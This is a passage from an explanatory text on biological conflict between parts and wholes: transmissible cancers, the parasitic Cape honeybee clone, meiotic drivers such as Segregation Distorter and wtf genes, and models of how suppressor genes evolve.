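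The results for lifespan are in some ways more puzzling. Neither Butler and colleagues nor Dujon and colleagues found that longer-lived mammals had significantly more cancer. If a cancer requires four mutations, and each cell lineage acquires them at a steady rate, then doubling the number of cells doubles the risk, but doubling the time multiplies it by about sixteen. One likely explanation is that longer-lived mammals acquire fewer mutations per year. Among nine species for which Compton and colleagues had data, those with lower mutation rates had fewer tumours.

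Most animals with tumours in Compton and colleagues' records died before reaching their species' average lifespan, so unusually long lives cannot be the only reason zoo animals get tumours. But many of these animals may have died of causes other than their tumours, and the records do not show how many fewer offspring they had because of them. The data therefore provide little evidence about how strongly selection acts against cancer in the wild.

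### Cancers that spread between hosts

An ordinary cancer dies with its host, however well its cells have competed, and the host's offspring start from a cell without the cancer's mutations. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* describes a cancer that outlived the animal it arose in because its living cells can move to new hosts.

The oldest known transmissible cancer in mammals spreads between dogs when they mate. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* puts its origin at 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, while *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* gives about 11,000. It now infects dogs in at least 90 countries. The tumour usually shrinks after three to nine months, and according to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, it rarely kills dogs other than puppies and those with weakened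 immune systems, so the immune system seems to be an important control. Selection among hosts may also have made the tumour milder, as it did with the myxoma virus, because a tumour that spreads by mating needs hosts that live long enough to mate.

Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which spread through bites and are usually fatal. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues, 2023) compared the genomes of 78 tumours of one cancer and 41 of the other, and estimated that the first arose in about 1986 and the second in about 2011. The older cancer evades the immune system by switching off genes for the surface proteins that help immune cells recognise foreign tissue. The younger cancer usually displays these proteins, but they may be too similar to the host's own to provoke an attack.

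Both cancers continue to evolve, and some of their mutations appear to have spread by selection. Stammnitz and colleagues also found signs that a new tumour can start from cells of more than one lineage. Infection therefore does not always create a single-cell bottleneck, and rival lineages can keep competing in the next host.

Such cancers reproduce without sex, so harmful mutations may build up in them. The dog cancer has taken mitochondria from its hosts at least five times in the past 2,000 years. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that it needs these replacements because its own mitochondria deteriorate. But any such decline can be slow. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria* describes a clam cancer that is more than 200 years old despite its unstable genome.

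### The Cape honeybee clone

In an ordinary honeybee colony, selfishness cannot build up over generations of workers, because every worker is the queen's daughter and workers' own eggs produce only males. But Cape honeybee workers, from the southern coast of South Africa, can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. The daughters are almost clones of their mother and can lay eggs themselves, so a line of workers can multiply inside a colony much as a tumour grows in a body.

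In 1990, beekeepers moved about 400 Cape honeybee colonies north into the range of another subspecies, the African honeybee. Cape workers entered the African colonies and began to reproduce. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that these workers lay eggs even when the host colony has a queen, and that the eggs escape policing. The host workers keep gathering food for the invaders until the colony dwindles and collapses (Allsopp, *Cape Honey Bee*).

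All these parasites descend from a single worker. By 2020 the clone had lasted almost 30 years, and Allsopp estimates that it kills 50,000 colonies a year. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* mentions only thousands of colonies, but puts the clone's range at about 275,000 square kilometres. In Live Science's *Single bee is making an immortal clone army*, the bee researcher Benjamin Oldroyd compares the clones to tumour cells. He says that individual clones are quite dysfunctional, but that the lineage continues as long as enough of them can exploit a host.

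Martin and colleagues call this a society that cannot control its members' selfish actions. The comparison with cancer is not exact, because the clones came from outside and are not related to the bees they exploit. The host colonies failed to keep them out and then to remove their eggs. Like the contagious cancers, the clones can destroy one host after another as long as they reach new ones in time.

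### What to look for in other wholes

The risk of new conflict depends on how many times parts copy themselves within the whole, and on how far a changed part can multiply before something stops it. At the mutation rate in the example, a body formed by 1,000 cell divisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a cell that has lost a given control. A whole can also avoid much of the risk by replacing its parts from a protected source, as an ordinary honeybee colony does when its queen produces each new generation of workers.

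The timing of the damage also matters. If it appears after the whole has reproduced, selection among wholes may hardly reduce it, even if it is severe, so examining only young wholes can miss the conflict. A changed part that can move to another whole is more dangerous still, because its lineage can keep evolving after the first whole has died.

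## Finding parts that bias their own transmission

The mutations behind a tumour normally die with the body, but genes in the cells that make eggs and sperm can pass to offspring. If one of these genes gets into more than half of a body's eggs or sperm, it can spread through a population even while harming the bodies that carry it. Starting each body from a single cell does not prevent this, because even identical cells have two versions of many genes, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm gets only one of them.

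### How meiosis gives each gene copy an equal chance

Meiosis is the pair of cell divisions that produces eggs, sperm and spores. It begins with a cell that has two versions of each chromosome.

1. The cell copies its DNA, so each chromosome consists of two identical strands.
2. The two versions of each chromosome pair up and swap matching segments, which biologists call recombination.
3. The first division sends the two versions into different cells.
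4. The second division separates the strands, leaving four cells with one copy of each chromosome.

In a male animal, all four cells produced by meiosis become sperm, while in a female one becomes the egg and the others break down. Normally chance alone determines which version of a chromosome a sperm or egg receives, so each gene copy reaches half of the offspring on average.

If each gene copy passes to half of an animal's offspring, a copy in an animal with eight offspring reaches four of them. A copy that raises the number of offspring to ten reaches five, and one that lowers it to six reaches three. Because its share is fixed, a copy can reach more offspring only if the animal has more, and this is true of every gene in the animal.

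A gene that reaches 90% of the offspring breaks this link. If it reduces the number of offspring from eight to six, it still reaches 5.4 of them on average, while genes on other chromosomes reach only three. Genes close to it on the same chromosome share its gain because they are usually inherited with it. Biologists call such a gene, or the set of linked genes responsible, a meiotic driver.

### Killing rival sperm and spores

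Some drivers disable the sperm or spores that do not carry them. In *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, Madgwick and Wolf (2021) distinguish drivers that attack cells carrying a particular target from drivers that poison every cell and protect only those with an antidote.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a male with one *Segregation Distorter* (*SD*) chromosome can pass it to nearly all his offspring. *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* (Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main components of *SD*. One is *Sd*, an extra, shortened copy of an ordinary gene. The other is a version of *Responder*, the stretch of repeated DNA that *SD* targets, which is too short to be affected. The standard laboratory strain has about 1,000 repeats there, while flies with *SD* chromosomes have about 20. Sperm with the long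 version fail to pack their DNA properly when the male also carries *SD*.

In Lewontin's account, the mouse gene *t* enters about 85% of a carrier's effective sperm. It is actually a block of linked genes that covers a third of a chromosome and uses a poison and an antidote. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, carriers produce equal numbers of sperm with and without *t*, but those without it have defective tails. Up to 99% of a male's offspring may then inherit *t*, whereas females pass it on to about half of theirs.

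Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017) showed in *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* that a single fission yeast gene, *wtf4*, produces both a poison and its antidote. The cell reads the gene from two starting points. The shorter product is a poison that spreads to all the spores, and the longer one is an antidote found mainly in spores that inherit the gene. When the researchers disabled only the poison, the gene still protected spores but no longer killed others. When they disabled only the antidote and paired the gene with a chromosome that lacked it, 14% of spores survived. Yeast without *wtf4* made healthy spores, so the gene has no apparent use in making them.

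### Moving into the egg

In females, a chromosome can gain an advantage without killing anything, because three of the four products of meiosis are lost anyway. Clark and Akera (2021), in *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*, list three requirements: only some of the cells can survive, the two versions of the chromosome must differ, and the spindle, the fibres that pull chromosomes apart, must have distinguishable sides.

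Experiments on mice show how these conditions can combine. Spindle fibres attach to a chromosome at its centromere, and some centromeres have six to ten times as many copies of a DNA repeat as others. These larger centromeres attract more of the proteins that loosen attachments. As the spindle moves towards the edge of the cell, fibres become less stable on the outer side, which leads to the discarded cell. A large centromere facing that side is therefore more likely to come loose, and the chromosome pair can then flip so that the large centromere faces the egg side. In one cross, the larger centromeres finally faced the egg side 62% of the time.

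The monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* has a driving centromere called *D*. In crosses within the species, 58% of offspring inherit *D*, and in crosses with another species, nearly all do. The mechanism of this drive is still unknown.

Maize has drivers away from the centromere, in dense regions of repeated DNA called knobs. They drive only when the plant has an unusual version of chromosome 10, called *Ab10*. Genes on *Ab10* produce motor proteins that attach to the knobs and pull them along the fibres faster than the centromeres move. Female meiosis in maize leaves four cells in a row, and only the bottom one leads to an egg. If the paired chromosomes have swapped segments between the centromere and the knob, each cell from the first division has one strand with a knob and one without. The motors then pull the knobs outwards into the top and bottom cells. About 83% of offspring inherit the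 knobs, and silencing the gene for the main motor protein removes the bias.

### Detecting a biased part

The basic test is to cross a carrier with a non-carrier and count how many offspring inherit the suspected driver. A strong bias is easy to see, but distinguishing 51% from 50% by two standard errors takes around 10,000 offspring. The counts can also mislead if some offspring die before being counted, so Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues corrected their *SD* figures for differences in survival.

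A population with a fair ratio can still have drivers. Once every individual has two copies of a driver, no chromosomes without it remain, so the counts show no bias. Madgwick and Wolf note that researchers often discover drivers by crossing different populations. For example, Nuckolls and colleagues discovered that *wtf* genes are drivers while studying two fission yeasts whose DNA is 99.5% identical but whose hybrids are nearly sterile.

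Biased transmission doesn't always show that a gene is promoting its own transmission. Some nematode worms have a third X chromosome, which has no partner to pair with during meiosis. Clark and Akera report that it moves towards the egg only about 29% of the time. No rival chromosome gains from this, and the offspring are more likely to have the normal number of chromosomes.

### When a costly driver spreads

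Let *c* be the fraction of offspring that a carrier loses because of a driver, and let (1 + *t*)/2 be the share of its remaining offspring that inherit the driver. The strength of the bias, *t* (not the mouse gene), is 0 for fair meiosis and 1 if every remaining offspring inherits the driver.

While the driver is rare, nearly all carriers have one copy and mate with non-carriers. An ordinary gene copy reaches half of a normal number of offspring. The driver reaches (1 + *t*)/2 of a number that is smaller by the factor 1 − *c*. Dividing the driver's success by the ordinary copy's gives (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*), so the driver spreads if

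(1 − *c*)(1 + *t*) > 1.

Madgwick and Wolf trace this condition to Egbert Leigh. With *t* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the driver reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring, and the left side is 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. The driver therefore becomes 26% more common each generation, although its carriers lose 30% of their offspring. At that rate it would go from one chromosome in 10,000 to one in 100 in about 20 generations. If one copy does as much harm as two, the driver keeps spreading until everyone has it. The bias then gives it no further advantage, but every individual still has 30% fewer offspring than before.

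A driver that works in only one sex gains half as much on average, so the condition becomes (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*/2) > 1. The table gives the largest fitness loss, *c*, at which a driver could spread when rare, if the loss is the same in males and females.

| Driver | Share of offspring inheriting it | Growth per generation without cost | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, both sexes | 90% | 1.80 | 44% |
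| Example, one sex | 90% | 1.40 | 29% |
| Maize knobs, females | 83% | 1.33 | 25% |
| *Mimulus* *D* within the species, females | 58% | 1.08 | 7% |

A driver that kills reduces its carrier's fertility less if the survivors can take the place of the dead. Suppose a rare driver kills every rival sperm, so that all of a male carrier's offspring inherit it. If this halves the number of his offspring, he passes on no more copies of the driver than he would of an ordinary gene. If the remaining sperm can fertilise all the eggs, he passes on twice as many. Females still pass the driver to half their offspring, so in this second case it becomes 1.5 times as common each generation.

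The yeast experiment comes close to the case without replacement. Nuckolls and colleagues put *wtf4* on one chromosome of a strain that had lacked it. Judging by a dye that stains dead cells, 54% of the spores were alive, and 96% of the viable spores they tested carried the gene, which gives about 52 living carriers per 100 spores. In a control without the gene, 96% of spores were alive, so each chromosome of the pair would be in 48 living spores per 100. The killing almost halved the number of living spores but produced hardly any extra copies of *wtf4*. To spread quickly when rare, the gene would need some further benefit, such as less competition for food among the survivors.

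### Costs that rise as the driver spreads

Many drivers do most of their harm to individuals with two copies. This harm hardly matters while a driver is rare, because few individuals have two copies. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* found that an *Ab10* driver that harmed only individuals with two copies could always invade, and settled at an intermediate frequency in about 98.5% of cases. When the model also let one copy do harm, with the amounts of harm drawn at random, a driver invaded in only about 6% of cases.

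The extreme case is a driver that does no harm in one copy and kills every zygote (fertilised egg) with two. Suppose that it reaches (1 + *t*)/2 of a carrier's offspring in both sexes, and let *p* be its frequency among eggs and sperm. If they combine at random, a fraction *p*² of zygotes have two copies and die, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one. The driver's frequency among the eggs and sperm of the survivors is then

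*p*′ = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)/(1 − *p*²) = *p*(1 + *t*)/(1 + *p*).

The frequency stops changing when *p* = *t*. With *t* = 0.8, a driver that begins at 1% passes 50% in nine generations and settles at 80%. At that frequency, 64 of every 100 zygotes have two copies and die, 32 have one, and four have none. The 32 carriers pass the driver to 90% of their eggs and sperm, so its frequency among all survivors' eggs and sperm returns to 80%. The driver persists even though selection removes most zygotes in every generation, whereas the same lethal gene would gradually disappear with fair meiosis.

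Most variants of the mouse *t* haplotype (a block of linked genes) kill embryos that inherit two copies. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when both parents carried *t*, average litter size fell from seven pups to four. This drop is expected if the mother passed *t* to half of the embryos and the father to about 85%, since about 43% of embryos (0.5 × 0.85) would then inherit two copies and die.

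But the deaths of embryos with two copies cannot explain how rare *t* is. If males pass it to 90% of their offspring and females to half, a version of the calculation with separate frequencies for eggs and sperm predicts that two-thirds of adult mice will carry it and that 20% of embryos will die. Yet carriers are rare in natural populations, according to *Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse*. *SD* is even further from the prediction. If it were lethal in two copies and males passed it to 99% of their offspring, about 45% of adults' chromosomes of that type would be *SD*, but under 5% are. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues suggest that selection against carriers, insensitive targets on rival chromosomes and suppressors elsewhere in the genome all help keep *SD* rare.

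### Recombination as a defence

*SD* shows why a driver with several components depends on keeping them together. There are four possible combinations of its two main components:

| Chromosome has *Sd* | Its own target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Insensitive | Disables rivals and survives |
| Yes | Sensitive | Disables sperm that carry it |
| No | Insensitive | Survives but disables no rivals |
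| No | Sensitive | Fails when paired with *SD* |

Recombination can turn the successful combination into the other combinations. If it separates the components in a fraction *R* of the sperm or eggs that would have carried both, the successful combination grows by a factor of roughly (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*)(1 − *R*). In the earlier example, this is 1.26(1 − *R*), which is below 1 if *R* is more than about 21%. If the components were on different chromosomes, *R* would be 50% and the factor would be 0.63. The combination would then break up faster than the bias could spread it, even if no other gene evolved to suppress the bias.

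Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues separated the parts of a form of *SD* common in Africa. To bias its own transmission, this form needs both *Sd* and something in or near two inversions, which are stretches of chromosome in reverse order that greatly reduce successful recombination with a normal chromosome. Chromosomes with both *Sd* and the inversions went to 96–98% of offspring. Those with only *Sd* went to 51%, and those with only the inversions to 55%, neither significantly different from half.

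Without selection, recombination would still halve the association between *Sd* and the inversions in about 28 generations. Yet among 204 chromosomes from Zambia, three had both, three had only *Sd*, and none had only the inversions. The researchers conclude that strong selection keeps the components together. The transmission bias itself can provide this selection, because only chromosomes with both components gain from it.

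Recombination fails as a defence when inversions lock a driver's components together, as the four inversions in the mouse *t* haplotype do. It also has little to separate in *wtf4*, where overlapping parts of one gene produce both poison and antidote. In maize, recombination between the centromere and the knob helps the driver. Without it, the two strands in each cell do not differ at the knob, so the driver cannot bias the second division.

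Inversions protect a driver but also let harmful mutations build up, because with little recombination a chromosome cannot easily exchange a damaged gene for a working one. Many of these mutations do most of their harm in two copies, so the harm increases as the driver spreads and more individuals carry two copies. Most of the African *SD* chromosomes that Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues studied are now lethal in two copies. The inversions that keep such a driver from breaking up may thus also keep it from taking over the population.

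### Drivers that persist

Some drivers that evade suppression last for a very long time without spreading to every individual or deteriorating. The *t* haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) examines another case, a driving X chromosome called *SR* in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. It lies within inversions more than a million years old. Males with *SR* father only daughters because their sperm with a Y chromosome fail. If *SR* replaced every other X chromosome, the population would run out of males, and *SR* has driven some laboratory populations extinct.

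In the wild, *SR* makes up about 30% of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico, becomes rarer further north and is absent in Canada. This pattern has lasted for at least 80 years. Price and colleagues found two likely reasons why *SR* does not take over:

- Females with two copies had fewer than half as many offspring as other females when the researchers controlled for the rest of the genome. Earlier experiments had given mixed results.
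- *SR* males transfer less sperm than other males. They can still fertilise a female that mates only once, but do poorly if she also mates with a normal male. Females mate with several males more often in the north, where *SR* is rare.

In a model, the difference in mating could not stabilise *SR* by itself, but it could if carrying two copies also greatly reduced a female's fitness. This explains a balance at one time better than a million years of persistence, because mutations should keep appearing on both kinds of X chromosome, and even a slightly stronger or less harmful *SR* could upset the balance. Price and colleagues also do not know why the *SR* chromosome has not steadily deteriorated, why females have not evolved to avoid *SR* males, or why multiple mating is more common in the north. The case is even stranger because no suppressor is known.

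Inversions do not completely isolate *SR* either. *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation* reports an experiment in which *SR* recombined with the standard chromosome. Selection therefore probably helps keep *SR*'s components together, as with *SD*.

The *wtf* genes have lasted much longer. De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*, found related genes in yeasts whose lineages separated more than 100 million years ago. They deleted seven of these genes, one at a time, in a distant relative of the original species, and three were clearly drivers. This shows that the family has persisted, but not that any single driver has. The genes have duplicated to new places and exchanged segments so often that new drivers may keep replacing old ones.

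Copying alone should not produce a new driver, because the antidote from the original gene also neutralises the copy's poison. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers* that recombination between *wtf* genes creates new poisons with matching antidotes. They joined pieces of two *wtf* genes in four ways and tested the results in baker's yeast. One combination made a poison that its own antidote neutralised but the original genes' antidotes did not. But it showed no drive in fission yeast crosses, so it remains uncertain whether recombination creates working drivers in nature.

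### Extra copies and inheritance from one parent

Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. If a transposon on one chromosome adds a copy to a different chromosome before meiosis, each offspring has a three-quarters chance of inheriting at least one copy, even though each copy has only the usual one-half chance of being passed on. Recombination is little help here, since each copy can multiply independently.

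Mitochondria can gain in another way, because in most animals and plants they are inherited only from the mother. In some flowering plants that normally make both pollen and seeds, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers 100 more on other plants, while a plant without pollen puts the saved resources into 20 extra seeds. The mitochondria then reach 120 seeds instead of 100, but each gene copy in the nucleus reaches half the seeds that the plant mothers or fathers, so its total falls from 100 to 60. All of a plant's own seeds inherit its mitochondria in either case, so the conflict can be detected only by comparing seeds with pollen, not by counting which seeds inherit the mitochondria.

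## Estimating whether the other parts will suppress a cheat

If a flowering plant's mitochondria stop it from making pollen, a nuclear gene that restored the pollen would benefit. Biologists use the term "suppressor" for a gene like this, which cancels the advantage of a cheat elsewhere in the genome.

In *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), Egbert Leigh argued that suppressors of selfish genetic elements should usually succeed. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission at a cost to the rest of the genome, so nearly all the other genes, which vastly outnumber it, would gain from stopping it. Leigh called them a parliament of genes, a slightly misleading name because genes do not act together. Each suppressor spreads only if its own copies gain. The large number of other genes makes suppression more likely because a suppressing mutation can occur in more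 places.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) lists four doubts about Leigh's argument. A suppressor may do more harm than the cheat does. It may spread so slowly that new cheats keep appearing in the meantime. The cheat may evolve into a form that is harder to suppress. And if a population retains both, mating can separate the cheat from its suppressor, so that the cheat does harm again.

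### When a suppressor spreads

Scott and West model a trait distorter, a gene that increases its own transmission by moving a trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring, away from the organism's optimum. Increasing the size of the distortion, *k*, increases the distorter's transmission but also increases *c*_trait, the fraction of offspring that the organism loses. The distorter spreads under the same condition as the costly drivers described earlier. Since one copy does as much harm as two, it keeps spreading until every individual has it.

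Suppose that a suppressor then appears on another chromosome. It switches the distorter off completely, at a cost of *c*_sup, which an individual pays only if it carries the distorter. Individuals without the suppressor have 1 − *c*_trait offspring, and those with it have 1 − *c*_sup. The suppressor therefore spreads if

*c*_sup < *c*_trait.

In one figure, Scott and West set *c*_trait to 0.9*k*^1.5, *c*_sup to 0.15 and the transmission bias *t* to 0.87*k*. The two costs are equal when *k* is about 0.30.

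| *k* | Share of a carrier's offspring inheriting the distorter | Offspring lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 2.8% | Distorter spreads to everyone and stays |
| 0.2 | 59% | 8.0% | Distorter spreads to everyone and stays |
| 0.3 | 63% | 14.8% | Distorter spreads to everyone and stays |
| 0.4 | 67% | 22.8% | Distorter spreads, but a suppressor then removes it |
| 0.5 | 72% | 31.8% | Distorter is too costly to spread at all |

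A surviving distorter can therefore do no more harm than suppressing it would, which here is 15%. If suppression did only 1% harm, no distorter with a *k* above about 0.05 would survive, and the largest lasting loss would be 1%.

A suppressor that acts only when the distorter is present takes away the distorter's transmission advantage. Suppression also lowers the fitness of individuals with both genes, but not of those without the distorter, so the distorter declines until it is gone. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers fitness whether or not an individual carries the distorter. The suppressor then spreads to everyone, and the distorter can remain, silent and harmless. In both cases, mating within the population exposes little hidden distortion, which largely answers the fourth doubt. Crosses with another population, whose members lack the suppressor, can still expose it.

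Suppression is also faster when the harm is greater. While nearly everyone has the distorter, a suppressor's frequency grows by a factor of (1 − *c*_sup)/(1 − *c*_trait) per generation. When *k* is 0.4, this factor is about 1.10, and a rare suppressor becomes a hundred times as common in 48 generations. When *k* is 0.31, just above the threshold, the same increase takes about 730 generations.

How reassuring this is depends on *c*_sup. Scott and West expect it to be low because cells can silence a gene before making any protein from it. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, for example, a suppressor called *Nmy* destroys the RNA copies of *Dox*, a gene that distorts the sex ratio. A negligible *c*_sup is a reasonable guess rather than a measured value. The limit also applies to each cheat separately. In Scott and West's genome-wide models, only the strongest unsuppressed distorter affects the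 trait. But ten cheats that each reduced a different component of fitness by 1% would together reduce overall fitness by nearly 10%, and a suppressor that itself reduced fitness by 2% would not spread against any of them.

### Why selection makes cheats more harmful

A distorter would be safe if it stayed weak. But it also competes with mutant versions of itself, and a stronger version often wins. In another of Scott and West's examples, *t* equals *k*, the organism loses a fraction *k*/2 of its offspring, and suppression costs 10%. A distorter with a *k* of 0.1 costs 5%, so no suppressor spreads. Suppose a mutant with a *k* of 0.3 then appears. In individuals with both versions, it enters 60% of the offspring. It also lowers its carriers' output from 95% to 85% of the maximum, but its success relative to an ordinary copy of the old version is

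(0.85 × 1.2)/0.95 = 1.07.

The mutant therefore spreads and raises the loss to 15%, which is more than is lost by suppressing it. In simulations of 2,000 individuals where both genes could change in strength, distorters and suppressors first grew stronger together, and then the distorters disappeared.

Scott and West conclude that trait distorters tend to evolve towards their own suppression. This depends on where selection stops favouring greater distortion, which is the point where a further increase in *k* would lose as many copies through reduced reproduction as it gained through transmission. With the functions in the table, that happens at a *k* of about 0.301, where the organism loses 14.9% of its offspring, just under the 15% that would bring in a suppressor. A single large mutation, say from 0.25 to 0.31, could still take the distorter over the threshold, but a series of small ones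 would not. If suppression reduced reproduction by only 5%, the threshold would be about 0.15, and small steps would take the distorter well past it. So their conclusion is convincing if suppression reduces reproduction only slightly, but if the reduction is large, a cheat can stay at its own optimum indefinitely.

The same overall pattern appeared in more specific models of a driving X chromosome, a gene active only when inherited from the mother, and a bacterial gene that moves between cells and makes them produce a shared resource.

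### A few genes against the rest

So far the model has assumed that a suppressor is available when needed. To relax this, Scott and West divide the genome into a "cabal", all the genes that gain from a particular distortion, and a "commonwealth", all the others. Let *θ* be the cabal's share of the genome. New distorters arise in the cabal, and each one lasts until a matching suppressor arises in the commonwealth. If genes spread quickly compared with these waiting times, the average distortion over evolutionary time is

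*kθρ*_D / [(1 − *θ*)*ρ*_S],

where *ρ*_D and *ρ*_S are the rates per gene at which distorters and suppressors arise. The size of the genome cancels out because a larger genome produces proportionally more of both. So does the general mutation rate.

Real cabals seem to be small. Genes on the X chromosome and in the cytoplasm both favour extra daughters, but in human females they make up only about 4% of the genome. If distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates, the average distortion is about 4% of *k*. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genes on the Y chromosome, which favour extra sons, are about 0.1% of the genome. However, being small does not guarantee that a cabal will be suppressed. If suppressors were ten times harder to produce than distorters, the average distortion from the 4% cabal would be about 42% of *k*.

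The formula also assumes that one distorter disappears before the next arrives. Scott and West dropped this assumption in simulations lasting 30,000 generations, with cabals of 10% and 50% of the genome. The smaller cabal produced little distortion, whatever the genome's size. With the larger cabal, larger genomes accumulated more distortion if each distorter needed its own suppressor, but less if every suppressor worked partly against all distorters. When the distorters' strength could also evolve, average distortion moved back toward the formula's prediction, because stronger distorters disappeared faster and overlapped less.

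The majority wins partly by definition, because Scott and West equate the individual's interest with whatever most of the genome favours, so a cabal can never exceed half of the genome. The more informative result is that a small minority causes little distortion.

### Evidence from flies

Driving X chromosomes fit the model fairly well. They give males too many daughters, whereas most of the genome does better with a more even sex ratio. In most species with such a driver, researchers have found suppressors on both the Y and the non-sex chromosomes. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and laboratory populations of two fly species evolved suppression in response to a driving X. A suppressor of another kind of sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in about five generations. But the model should also cover the *SR* chromosome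 of *D. pseudoobscura*, which has no known suppressor even though it is over a million years old.

*Segregation Distorter* (*SD*), the fruit fly driver that disables rival sperm, falls outside Scott and West's model. As they point out, it gains by killing sperm, not by changing a trait of the fly. If its carriers lose fertility, *SD* loses too, so there is no lasting conflict between its interests and those of the other genes over the fly's traits. Their interests still conflict over the killing, because a gene on another chromosome shares the lost fertility and gets no benefit. *SD* is therefore a fair test of Leigh's general argument, but not of Scott and West's threshold.

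*SD* makes up less than 10% of the relevant chromosomes in each population studied. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, investigated two possible reasons, using 90 inbred fly strains from North Carolina. The flies might have lost *Responder*, the repeated DNA that *SD* targets, or they might have suppressors. The researchers estimated the number of repeats in three ways and crossed each strain with flies carrying a powerful *SD* chromosome, which a male normally passes to all his offspring.

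Only two strains appeared to have an insensitive target. Of the other 88, 74 (84%) reduced *SD*'s share of the offspring below 90%, the researchers' criterion for suppression. When the males' X chromosome came from a stock without suppressors, 51 strains (58%) still met the criterion, because of suppressors on other chromosomes or a less sensitive target. The article's abstract gives a total of 52 out of 90. The reciprocal crosses suggested that 46 strains had suppressors on the X and none had them on the Y.

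Chang and colleagues traced one strong suppressor to a stretch of the X chromosome containing 88 genes. *SD* males with this suppressor averaged 225 offspring and those without it 104, so the suppressor greatly benefits its carrier when *SD* is present. None of the DNA variants that might mark this suppressor occurred in more than half of the strains with strong X-linked suppressors, so the population probably has several different ones.

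Suppressors are clearly common here, and most flies still have the target. The title's claim that suppression "halts" *SD* is less certain, because the researchers did not track *SD*'s frequency over time and *SD* chromosomes also carry harmful mutations. It is also uncertain whether *SD* made the suppressors common. They are frequent in Texas populations without *SD* too, and disrupting any of many genes can change *SD*'s strength, so some suppressors may have spread for other reasons.

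### A suppressor that is itself selfish

Suppressing a cheat does not always restore fairness. In *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) studied *wtf13*, a fission yeast driver that, like *wtf4*, makes a poison and an antidote. In cells with one copy of *wtf13*, 97% of the surviving spores inherited it. A related gene, *wtf18-2*, makes only an antidote, which works against *wtf13*'s poison. When the researchers put the two genes at the same position on opposite chromosomes, half of the spores inherited each gene and fertility was normal.

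In that cross, however, every spore inherited one gene or the other. The researchers also made cells in which some spores would inherit neither, and spores with neither gene turned up only about an eighth as often as spores with both. The antidote from *wtf18-2* protects only the spores that inherit it. As a result, 73.4% of the surviving spores carried *wtf18-2*, about the same as the 72.7% that carried the driver.

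Counting spores shows why selection can favour such a suppressor. Suppose the driver and the suppressor are on different chromosomes, a cell has one copy of each, and the poison kills every unprotected spore.

| | Surviving spores out of four | Survivors with the driver | Survivors with the suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppressor | 2 | 2 | – |
| Suppressor that protects every spore | 4 | 2 | 2 |
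| Suppressor that protects only its own spores | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Without the suppressor, an ordinary gene copy on the second chromosome would be in only one surviving spore on average. Both kinds of suppressor raise that to two, but the selfish kind also leaves one fewer competing spore. Selection on the other genes can therefore favour a suppressor that leaves a quarter of the spores dead over the one that is best for the whole.

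*wtf18-2* arose by chance in a laboratory, probably when part of *wtf13* overwrote the end of an existing gene, *wtf18*. It shows what a suppressor can do, but not that this one would spread in nature. The original *wtf18* does not suppress *wtf13*, and undoing even one of the changes in the protein stopped *wtf18-2* from working. A driver's mechanism can also rule out some kinds of suppressor. Madgwick and Wolf note that a gene that blocked a driver's antidote but not its poison would kill the cell it was in.

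### Suppressors near the cheat and far from it

Leigh's majority consists mainly of genes on other chromosomes, which are unlinked to the cheat, so offspring inherit them independently of it. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, asked whether suppressors of meiotic drivers come from these genes. Selection favors resistance more strongly in genes on the rival chromosome, because the driver reduces their own transmission.

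In Veller's model, an individual with one copy of the driver passes it to (1 + *δ*)/2 of its offspring and suffers no harm, while an individual with two copies loses a fraction *s* of its offspring. The driver settles at a frequency of *p* = *δ*/*s*. A suppressor that arises right next to the non-driving version stays with it and avoids the harm entirely, which gives it an advantage of about *p*²*s*. An unlinked suppressor has an advantage of about 2*p*²(1 − *p*)*δs*, because it only makes its carrier's offspring slightly less likely to inherit the driver along with it.

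With *s* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the driver settles at 50% and lowers the population's average fitness by 2.5%. The closely linked suppressor has an advantage of 2.5%, and the unlinked one has an advantage of 0.125%. Half of the linked suppressors are lost because they arise next to the driver. Even so, a new linked suppressor is ten times as likely to establish itself as an unlinked one.

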